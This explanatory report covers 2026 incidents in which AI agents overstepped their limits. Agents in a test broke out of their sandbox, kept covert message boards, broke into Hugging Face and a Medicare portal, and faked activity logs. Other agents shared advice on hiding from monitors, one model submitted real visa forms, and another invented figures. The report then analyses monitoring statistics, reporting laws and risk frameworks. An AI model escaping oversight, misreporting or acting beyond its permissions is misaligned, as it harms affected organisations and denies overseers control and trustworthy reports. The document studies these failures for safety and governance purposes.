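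The gains are modest, and most of the experiments allowed a fairly high 25% chance of a false alarm. The measure of risk is also an average over the whole period since monitoring began, so a long period of good performance delays the alarm. Suppose a model's error rate jumps from 5% to 15% after a year, and the company tolerates a rise of five points. The average would take another full year to pass 10%, even with perfect data. Zhang and colleagues say they are looking for persistent decline and that other methods target the current rate. The company could restart the average with each new model, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

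The method is much less useful for rare misbehaviour. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the delay when the change is present from the start. For a rise from 1 to 2 bad replies per 100,000, the formula gives a delay of about 850,000 trusted labels if people do all the labelling, even with a 20% chance of a false alarm. The error-prone grader in the ChatGPT example would reduce that number by less than 5%, because most of its flags are wrong.

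### Stopping an answer while the model is writing it

An alarm about the average error rate comes too late for the users who have already received bad answers. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor each answer or conversation as it unfolds. A second model scores how safe the text looks after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. The operator can then stop the answer or send it to a person.

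This could also produce false alarms through repeated checking, since a long answer has many chances to get one low score. Schirmer and colleagues allow for that when they set the threshold. They take past outputs that people or another model have labelled as safe, and count an output as a false alarm if its score falls below the threshold at any step. For n safe outputs and a permitted false-alarm rate ε, they choose the highest threshold for which

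(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 199 safe past outputs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of those outputs. This keeps the false-alarm rate within 5% on average, provided the past outputs resemble those in live use. A stricter version of this rule makes it likely that the threshold chosen from any one set of past outputs keeps the rate within 5%.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on maths problems, on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and on single exchanges with harmful content. Both kept false alarms within the permitted rate. On the maths problems, both versions flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. A more complicated sequential test caught more of the errors but flagged them later.

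Detection depended more on the quality of the score than on the statistical method. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful single exchanges when it used a scoring model trained for the task, but less than 80% of the harmful conversations when it used a general safety classifier. Using the model's own confidence in its words as the score takes almost no extra computation, but at a 30% false-alarm rate it caught only about half of the wrong maths solutions, while a dedicated scoring model caught over 90%.

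A large service would also need a lot of data to apply the calibration rule. A 5% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 500,000 of the cloud company's tasks a month. To guarantee a rate of 1 in 100,000, the company would need at least 99,999 labelled safe outputs, with no false alarms among them. Schirmer and colleagues' method can instead limit the share of bad outputs that the monitor misses, but this requires examples of bad outputs. Keeping misses to 5% requires at least 19 examples, which would take 19 years to collect if a company's agent lost a customer's records once a year. The company could use staged failures or near misses, but these may not resemble real failures.

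### Failures that leave the signal unchanged

An alarm from any of these methods shows that a measured signal has changed or crossed a limit, but not why. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) criticize both 2026 methods for this limitation and propose a system that would also estimate the source of the risk.

Some failures, such as running a permitted command on the wrong folder, don't affect the count of blocked attempts. A grader that reads only the agent's messages may see an ordinary report that the job is finished. More frequent checks or a better confidence sequence would not help, because the error isn't in the data. The company would need a different measurement, such as comparing each customer's files before and after the task.

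A failure can make an indicator look better. While the company's permission check was switched off for six hours, it blocked no deletions, so the gap between blocked attempts grew as it would if the agent had become safer. The agent completes about 82,000 tasks in six hours, and at one attempt per million tasks, there is a 92% chance of seeing none in that time even with the check working. A chart that also raised an alarm for unusually long gaps, with a 5% false-alarm rate per gap, would do so only after three million tasks without a blocked attempt, or about nine days. If the company instead sent a harmless test deletion through the check every hour, it would find the fault within an hour.

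## Unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2026 and what was reported

OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alarms about its agents on 27 June and 5 July 2026. Staff investigated both times, and the company continued testing. On 11 July the agents began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The break-in was the best known of several incidents that year in which agents acted on other people's systems without anyone's permission. These incidents are too few to establish a trend, but their dates show how long developers took to notice what their agents had done and to tell the people affected.

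### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents broke out while trying to solve the test, and turned to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the solutions. The main dates are:

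| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to get past the block on internet access and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving one another messages in a shared software repository |
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet, and an internal team sees some of this at about the same time |
| 26 June | Agents in the hacking test gain administrator access to the repository |
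| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious network activity, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alarm follows a crash of the repository, and staff discover the takeover and shut the repository down |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and agents reach the internet again the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
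| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A third alarm alerts OpenAI to agents breaking into its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the breach |

Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, KQED reports. None of OpenAI's three alarms concerned the attack, and the activity behind the third played no part in it. Staff linked the agents to the attack after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

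Agents took over the repository on 26 June, and a security tool raised an alarm about the same test a day later. OpenAI's responders learned that agents were using the repository as a message board. The response left the agents running, yet OpenAI would have scored very well on a common indicator, time to first alarm, which was one day. After the July alarm, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

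A more useful measure would be the time from the first sign of trouble to a decision by someone with the authority to stop the agents. An internal team saw unauthorised internet access around 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI blocked the hacking test altogether. The May activity came from different runs, so stopping those runs alone would not have prevented the breach. But the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the first one existed.

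This timeline depends largely on OpenAI's account. The company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but limited the dates they could examine. Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, while an August article in Fortune (2026) says 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and 700 had joined the attack, but they did not investigate why the tests were still running.

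### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It read public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The Australian government considered the impact fairly minor.

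OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, just under 83 days after the agent got in, between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June. Both times are Australian and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which uses government correspondence released on 23 November. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts one day more because it uses the American date for the breach, 18 June, and the Australian date for the email. The extra day hardly matters here, but it would if the law set a deadline of two days.

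OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened. The company then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the delay by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

Services Australia added several days to the delay. It checked the inbox once a day, and staff saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline on 15 September. Anyone else who found the vulnerability could therefore have exploited it for at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until 19 September.

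OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because it searched its old records. After the Hugging Face breach, it began a review of billions of past test and training runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the review found activity on several Australian government sites. The government later concluded that the activity on the sites other than Medicare's was normal.

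### Other incidents and who found them

Outside researchers uncovered a third OpenAI case. Its agents had used a nearly dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). The agents made more than 15,000 edits, some of which shared advice on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) cites Reuters' finding that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

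Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their agents within days of OpenAI's July announcement, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes. In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases. In one, it had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) also reports that Anthropic detected the false murder tip of 18 July in late September and told the Philadelphia police in early October.

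These are the delays for the three cases with the clearest dates:

| Incident | Who found it first | From action to discovery by the developer | From discovery to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| False police tip | Anthropic | About 10 weeks | Roughly one or two weeks |

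The Hugging Face delay runs from the first break-in on 11 July to the day OpenAI made the connection. It would be 12 days if counted from 8 July, when the agents returned to the internet.

Developers cannot rely on their own monitors to find every incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to detect an intrusion, and a smaller victim might never have noticed one.

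### Discovery and notification times as indicators

Time to discovery is a poor indicator on its own because it leaves out undiscovered incidents. Suppose agents take ten unauthorised actions in one month. Staff find five of them after five days and the other five in a review after 100 days. A report at the end of the following month would show five incidents and an average discovery time of five days. After the review, the figures for the same month would be ten incidents and 52.5 days, although neither the agents nor the original monitoring had changed.

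The indicator therefore gets worse when a company searches its old logs, even though regulators should want companies to do this. If OpenAI had skipped its review, it would have had no Medicare case to explain. A fairer test of detection would use staged incidents, like the hourly test deletions at the cloud company. The company knows how many there were and when each one began, including those its monitors missed. However, staged incidents may be easier to catch than real ones.

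Time to notification would suit a threshold better, because developers control how quickly they notify others after discovering an incident. Regulators also wouldn't need to establish a trend, since a single case can be enough to cross the threshold, as with the NRC's new indicator for emergency equipment. An AI regulator could count every case in which a developer took more than, say, 15 days to warn an affected organisation. The Medicare case would have exceeded that limit, but the Hugging Face breach would not have.

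Such a rule would give developers a reason to delay official discovery, for example by keeping a case "under investigation" until they were ready to disclose it. The clock should therefore start with the first internal record of the behaviour, which an outside investigator can check. In the Medicare case, that record dates from 12 August or earlier, regardless of what OpenAI still had to validate.

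### A test with a known denominator

None of these cases gives a rate of unauthorised actions. In its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned internet actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval would be 4.0% to 14.6%. Runs of the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

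As with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the 8.2% rate describes the test rather than ordinary use, because the testers choose the tasks, the agent's access and the safeguards. The test doesn't support a prediction of 820,000 unsanctioned actions a month from the cloud company's 10 million monthly tasks, because most of those tasks are routine file moves that give an agent little reason to use the internet.

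The figure is more useful for comparing models on the same tests, though 122 runs can reliably reveal only large differences. If a later model took such actions in 5 of 122 runs, half as many, the difference could easily be chance. The improvement would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the later model took them in two runs or fewer.

OpenAI's review of old runs could provide a denominator closer to real conditions. If reviewers had confirmed the cases, dividing the number of unauthorised actions found by the number of runs searched would give a lower bound on the rate for that mix of testing and training.

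### Incidents before release

The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches and Anthropic's October cases all occurred during internal testing. An indicator limited to customers' use, such as OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations, would not have detected them. The released version of a model may also be safer than the one under test. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but it had not applied them to the test.

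In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect the gap between internal and public models to grow, since developers are the first to use their most capable systems and often run them with fewer restrictions. Exposure should therefore include internal runs, counted separately from customers' tasks. Combining the two counts could hide a dangerous testing environment among a much larger number of harmless conversations.

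### What developers must report

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of an incident, which has four categories:

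- unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is hurt, and it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke deception. At a hearing on 10 August, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". In July, Arnold and Llerena had considered this arguable. They thought the breach might count as deception, and that a hacking test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, but they doubted that the breach showed a materially greater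 risk of catastrophe.

Later in August, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthened the case for reporting. The finding supports the claim of deception but does not settle the question about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on how much an incident reveals about risk, which officials often cannot judge without a report. Even a mandatory report would contain little more than a date and a short summary.

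The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These incidents are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of certain fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have reporting duties, but many of the rules for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. Hennis argues that the wiki case fell below the threshold, since unwanted posts on a dormant site hardly amount to serious property damage. This is a consultant's reading, but it seems right.

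The US federal government began building a broader process in October. According to Hoefer, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a way to report them. A day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. The guidance defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits or human oversight, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

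The three approaches would probably treat the events at OpenAI as follows:

| Rule | Failed attempt to get online, 8 May | Takeover of the repository, 26 June | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Not reportable, according to state officials |
| EU AI Act | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | OpenAI notified the authorities |
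| US federal guidance | Near miss | Control incident | Control incident |

The federal definition is the only one of the three that clearly covers the takeover, which happened 15 days before the breach. But the guidance is voluntary, so a developer could report minor cases and not report an embarrassing one. The guidance could eventually affect state law, because SB 53, as published on CounselStack, lets California's emergency office designate federal rules or guidance with reporting standards substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

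### Near misses, selective disclosure and not looking

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September, argues that current rules do not reliably reveal incidents. In places that already had reporting laws, people outside the AI companies learned of the year's cases from voluntary disclosures, breached companies, independent researchers and government testers. GovAI recommends making near misses reportable, including those in training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, rules on preserving data, better ways to identify whose agent took an action, and follow-up checks that developers fix the faults.

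The Hugging Face timeline supports including near misses. By 26 May, 46 days before the first break-in, agents had reached the internet without permission. A duty to report this might have forced someone senior to read about the message board. But it would not have guaranteed a better decision, because the responders in June knew about the board and still let the test continue.

Reporting every near miss separately would be unworkable. The cloud company's agent attempts about 100 actions outside its permissions each month, and nearly all of them are harmless. Regulators could ask for individual reports only when an attempt gets past at least one control, and for a monthly count of the other attempts alongside the number of tasks. Analysts could then score the individual cases by how likely they were to have become accidents, as the NRC does with precursors. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems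 for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which RAND hosts, draws on nine safety-critical industries and discusses how to divide reporting between mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

OpenAI has started a voluntary reporting system. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of misbehaviour. In one, an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, including some to disregard its normal constraints. In another, a model used an exposed access key without permission and then invented the figures it could not find. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August, so OpenAI published the cases between 38 and 114 days after finding them. OpenAI says it will now publish sooner,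 even when it has not fully fixed the behaviour.

These reports are useful for understanding how agents fail, but they are poor indicators of how often it happens. OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge safety assumptions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). A failure that became common could therefore disappear from the reports because it was no longer new. OpenAI itself cautions that the reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Any employee can propose a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it.

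The first six reports did not mention the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had recorded it over a month earlier. OpenAI puts cases affecting another organisation on what it calls its "Slow Track". This is reasonable, since publishing a vulnerability before the victim has fixed it could invite more attacks, but it means that cases with real victims appear last. Victims may also want a delay. After Services Australia learned of the breach, its security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the agency's consent.

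Mandatory reporting can give companies a reason to avoid learning about incidents. The EU's 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer can avoid triggering it by not searching its logs. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law also gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, could be used against the company in court. GovAI suggests piloting legal protection for companies that report early and honestly. That seems worth trying for near misses, where it would not weaken any victim's claim, but harder to justify for a case like Medicare.

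A regulator could also require a minimum amount of review. Each quarter, the developer would check a random sample of its agents' runs, including internal ones, and report the sample size and what it found. If it found 40 near misses in 100,000 runs one quarter and 300 in a million the next, the count would have risen more than sevenfold because it reviewed more runs, but the rate would have fallen from 40 to 30 per 100,000.

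## Proposed indicators for general-purpose AI and a worked reactor-style index

A rate of 30 near misses per 100,000 runs is useful as an indicator only if somebody has decided what rate is too high and what the developer must do when it is reached. The NRC did both for reactors with its colour bands. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method for developers of advanced AI to do the same.

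### Pairing risks with safeguards

Campos and colleagues, most of whom worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, start with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. They prefer to express this as a probability and a size of loss. Where nobody can quantify the harm, the developer can describe a scenario and limit its probability. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That is very permissive, since at that limit such damage would be more likely than not within seven years. For comparison, they cite the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

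The developer then needs to measure whether it is within the tolerance. A key risk indicator measures the source or level of a risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures whether a safeguard works well enough to keep the risk within tolerance, such as how often people can trick the model into breaking its rules. Campos and colleagues pair the thresholds, so that if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to meet a matching one. If it doesn't, the developer has to pause development until it does.

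Their example, which they label fictional, uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the developer has to protect it at security level 3, on a scale that RAND researchers devised for guarding models against theft. The aim is to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (The printed sentence has "below $500M", presumably by mistake.)

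Campos and colleagues don't show how the 60%, the level 3 and the 1% are related, but an example with invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose that thieves who stole a model with a score of 60% would have a 20% chance of causing that much damage within a year. To keep the overall risk below 1%, the developer has to keep the chance of theft below 1% / 20%, or 5% a year. Security level 3 is the right requirement if it achieves this. If a later model scored 80% and gave thieves a 50% chance, the limit on the chance of theft would fall to 2%. Any two of the model's score, the security level and the overall risk determine the third. Campos and colleagues expect developers mostly to adjust the model's capabilities, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks.

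This pair of thresholds covers only theft. A criminal with an ordinary paid account can misuse the model without stealing it, so the developer needs another pair for misuse. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a budget that developers divide among risks. If theft and misuse each received half of the 1% tolerance, the limit on theft in the first case would fall from 5% to 2.5%.

The budget also has to account for the risk from other developers. If 12 companies each ran an independent 1% annual risk, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 11% a year. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation, and that developers should publish their own until regulators do.

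By the rule of three, confirming a 1% annual risk through observation alone would take 300 years without a disaster, so the estimate has to come from a model of how the harm would happen. Campos and colleagues recommend surveying experts, for instance on which hacking task an AI model would have to complete to raise a crime group's odds of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. These estimates have a weaker basis than those in reactor models because nobody can test the experts' answer the way engineers can test a generator every month. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard threshold keeps risk within tolerance.

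Most of the risk indicators that Campos and colleagues propose also differ from the NRC's in what they measure. A reactor's shutdown rate can change from one quarter to the next while the plant stays the same, but a model's score on a fixed test should change only when someone improves the model or the tools around it. The score shows what the model could do, but not how often anything goes wrong in use. Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat these tests regularly after release and to add indicators from live use, such as incidents found in the logs.

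One of their suggested control indicators for live use is the number of interactions per month in which someone gets past the model's safeguards. This count lacks a denominator. The developer could divide it by the number of attempts, but would have to detect the attempts first.

### What developers have committed to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues, including Campos, later used this framework to score 12 companies' published safety policies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A policy gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments.

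The median overall score was 18%, and the range was from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that copied the best policy on every criterion would have scored 54%. For the part that covers risk tolerance and the paired thresholds, the median was 17%, and even copying the best would have earned only 39%. These are some of the results on indicators:

| What the policy should contain | Scores |
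|---|---|
| Risk thresholds in words | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta highest, at 50% |
| Risk thresholds in numbers | Eight of 12 at 10% or below |
| Security targets in words | G42 highest, at 90% |
| Security targets in numbers | Google DeepMind at 50%, ten of 12 at 0% |
| Misuse safeguard targets in words | OpenAI highest, at 75% |
| Misuse safeguard targets in numbers | None above 10% |
| Reasons why the paired thresholds keep risk within tolerance | Google DeepMind highest, at 50%, and six at 10% or below |
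| A commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short | Four at 50%, eight at 25% or below |
| Regular checks of risk indicators | From 0% for Cohere to 64% for Anthropic |
| Regular checks of control indicators | Anthropic and OpenAI highest, at 43%, and six at 10% or below |

OpenAI has set one of the few numerical risk thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. It applies if OpenAI achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Most of the other companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

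The lack of numerical targets for misuse safeguards is the most important gap for monitoring after release. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past the safeguards should succeed, and they found nothing like it in the policies they reviewed. Measurement is only part of the problem, since OpenAI already estimates how often ChatGPT misbehaves per 100,000 turns, though in documents that the review did not score. The policies lack a commitment to act when such a rate reaches a stated level.

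OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies also let them judge their safeguards partly against those of competitors. Under its policy, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another company had released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little to the total risk. A threshold that depends on competitors in this way can loosen even when safety has not improved.

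The scores measure what companies have written, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. They also measure agreement with SaferAI's own framework, and SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. The review first appeared in December 2025. These scores come from a revised version, which notes that Anthropic replaced the reviewed policy in February 2026. The finding that no company had a numerical target for misuse safeguards is less open to dispute than the percentages, because anyone can check it by reading the policies.

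### Estimating hidden risk from behaviour

Campos and colleagues rely on people to choose the measurements and interpret them. CENTRY, which Banerjee and Raju proposed in 2026, would automate much of this. It monitors an AI system's inputs and outputs without access to its internal workings. Banerjee and Raju assume that the system has three hidden risk levels, one each for its data, hardware and model, and that these levels change slowly compared with the conversation.

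At each step, CENTRY predicts the next exchange and calculates how improbable the actual one was:

surprise = −ln(predicted probability)

It then updates its estimates of the three hidden levels. If a level is too high, it changes that part of the system, for example by switching off a data source.

Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. A clinician asks about taking two drugs together, and the assistant replies, without citing a source, that no special monitoring is needed. CENTRY had assigned a 4% probability to such a confident, unsourced reply, so the surprise is 3.2, above the example's threshold of 2.5. CENTRY's estimate of the hidden data risk now has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The data risk rating, defined as the probability that this hidden value is above zero, is 97.7%. The ratings for hardware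 and the model are 1.1% and 3.6%. Because the data rating is above 90%, CENTRY requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer, and predicts that this will lower the data rating to 2%.

Banerjee and Raju chose all of these numbers, including the hidden values that point to the data as the cause. The example therefore shows how the arithmetic works, but not that CENTRY could identify the right cause. They say they have not yet validated CENTRY experimentally on large AI systems or benchmark datasets. They also prove several mathematical guarantees, which depend on assumptions such as accurate probability estimates and interventions that work. A developer would mainly want to know whether a real system meets those assumptions.

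In CENTRY, a rating of 97.7% means 97.7% confidence that a hidden number is above zero, not a 97.7% chance of harm. Even if the estimates were accurate, nobody could compare that rating with a tolerance of one accident in a given number of years. The surprise threshold would also produce many alarms. A threshold of 2.5 flags any kind of reply with a predicted probability below about 8%, so if the 4% prediction is right, one such query in 25 will raise a flag when nothing has changed. A flag in CENTRY leads only to further checks, but a busy service would have many to make.

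Learning to tell the three causes apart requires past cases in which investigators established the cause, but serious cases are scarce. Banerjee and Raju suggest creating cases through controlled experiments. Engineers would degrade the data, restrict the hardware or substitute a weaker model, then check whether the matching rating rose while the other two stayed the same. This would be a good first test, and engineers could run it without waiting for an accident.

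### A reactor-style index for an agent service

Campos and colleagues recommend that AI developers borrow probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear power, but they don't work out an index like the ones reactors have. This section sketches one for the cloud company's agent service, using only illustrative figures.

Suppose that half of the agent's 100 monthly attempts to act outside its permissions would change or delete something, and that the company counts only these 50. The permission check, which is ordinary software, wrongly allows 1% of them. A monitor then reads each action before it takes effect and can stop it. The monitor is a language model, and it misses 5%. If the two safeguards fail independently, the expected number of uncontained events, meaning attempts that neither safeguard stops, is

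50 × 12 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.3 per year

An attempt corresponds to a loss of grid power at a reactor, and the result corresponds to core damage frequency. An uncontained event is not necessarily a disaster, because the company may be able to restore the data from a backup.

The two safeguards could also fail for the same reason. An agent might run a script with a harmless name that deletes files, and neither the check nor the monitor might recognise what it does. Suppose that 10% of the permission check's failures also defeat the monitor, which still misses 5% of the rest:

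50 × 12 × 0.01 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.87 per year

The expected number of uncontained events nearly triples, but the separate failure rates barely change, as with the driverless car's sensors. The permission check still fails 1% of the time, and the monitor's miss rate over all attempts rises only from 5% to 5.1%.

The company can also use the index to set the kind of paired thresholds that Campos and colleagues want. Suppose it tolerates one uncontained event every two years. At 600 attempts a year, the two safeguards together can miss at most 0.5 / 600, or 0.083%, of attempts. Independent safeguards miss 0.05%, which is within the limit, but safeguards with the shared failures miss 0.145%. If attempts rose to 100 a month, the limit would halve to 0.042%, and even the independent safeguards would exceed it.

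Another use is to compare possible improvements:

| Change | Events per year if failures are independent | Events per year with 10% shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Half as many attempts | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Permission check fails half as often | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Monitor misses half as many | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Half as many shared failures | – | 0.59 |

If the safeguards are independent, the company might as well choose the cheapest of the first three improvements. If they share failures, a better monitor helps much less. Even a monitor that caught every attempt except those that defeat both safeguards would leave 0.6 uncontained events a year.

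### Live counts and drills

The company can count attempts from its logs. If one month's count is 50, the true rate is probably between 37 and 66 a month, and a year's count of 600 narrows this to between 46 and 54. The other inputs are harder to get:

| Input | Value | From live counts? | From drills? | After a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 a month | Yes | No | Count again |
| Permission check failures | 1% | Only those that someone finds later | Yes | Keep, unless the new model attempts different things |
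| Monitor misses | 5% | Partly, from attempts the check blocked | Yes | Measure again |
| Permission failures that also defeat the monitor | 10% | No, at about 0.6 a year | Yes | Measure again |

When the permission check wrongly allows an action, it probably records the action as permitted, so most of its failures won't be apparent from the logs. Engineers can measure the failure rate by sending forbidden actions to a copy of the check and counting how many it allows. The hourly test deletion described earlier would reveal an outage, but it tests the same rule every time. To find gaps in the rules, engineers need a varied set of actions, preferably based on real attempts. If the check allowed 10 out of 1,000, its true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. If the safeguards fail independently and the other inputs are known exactly, the index would be between 0.14 and 0.55.

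The company can estimate the monitor's miss rate partly from live data. The check blocks about 594 of the year's 600 attempts, and if the monitor also reads these, the company should find that the monitor misses about 30 of them. But the attempts that matter are the six that the check allows, and those may be harder for the monitor to detect.

Collecting 100 of those from live use would take about 17 years. In a drill, engineers could send 10,000 varied actions to the copy of the check and give the monitor the 100 or so that the check allowed. If the safeguards were independent, the monitor would miss about five, with only a 3% chance of missing ten or more. With the shared failures, it would miss 14 or 15, and the chance of missing ten or more would be 93%. The company could find the shared weakness in an afternoon. If it waited for uncontained events, ten years of counts would give it only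 about a 76% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.87 from one of 0.3.

As with the NRC's emergency drills, the result depends on how realistic the exercise is. When engineers write the tests, they tend to think of the same tricks they thought of when designing the safeguards, so the 10,000 actions would not test for a shared weakness that nobody has thought of.

### Can anyone estimate how often an AI fails?

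In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). They wrote that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component", so a plant can't easily rely on one for a safety function. They also thought that testing alone could not give significant assurance about most AI systems, because these have far too many internal states. The paper sets out non-binding principles, but its co-authors include the agency that runs the reactor indicators.

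Since then, Jones and colleagues, and Angell and colleagues, have estimated small probabilities of bad replies to particular prompts or sets of prompts. OpenAI has forecast how often ChatGPT would misbehave in ordinary conversations, and its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. All these estimates assume that future prompts will resemble the ones in the sample. The regulators' sentence is therefore too strong today for a chatbot in familiar use, but it still seems about right for an agent in situations that nobody has sampled.

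The index avoids part of this problem because it counts the agent's attempts at forbidden actions and doesn't need to predict when they will happen. It relies on the safeguards to stop those attempts. The regulators recommended a similar approach. If conventional systems limit what an AI can do, people can trust the whole arrangement rather than the AI itself.

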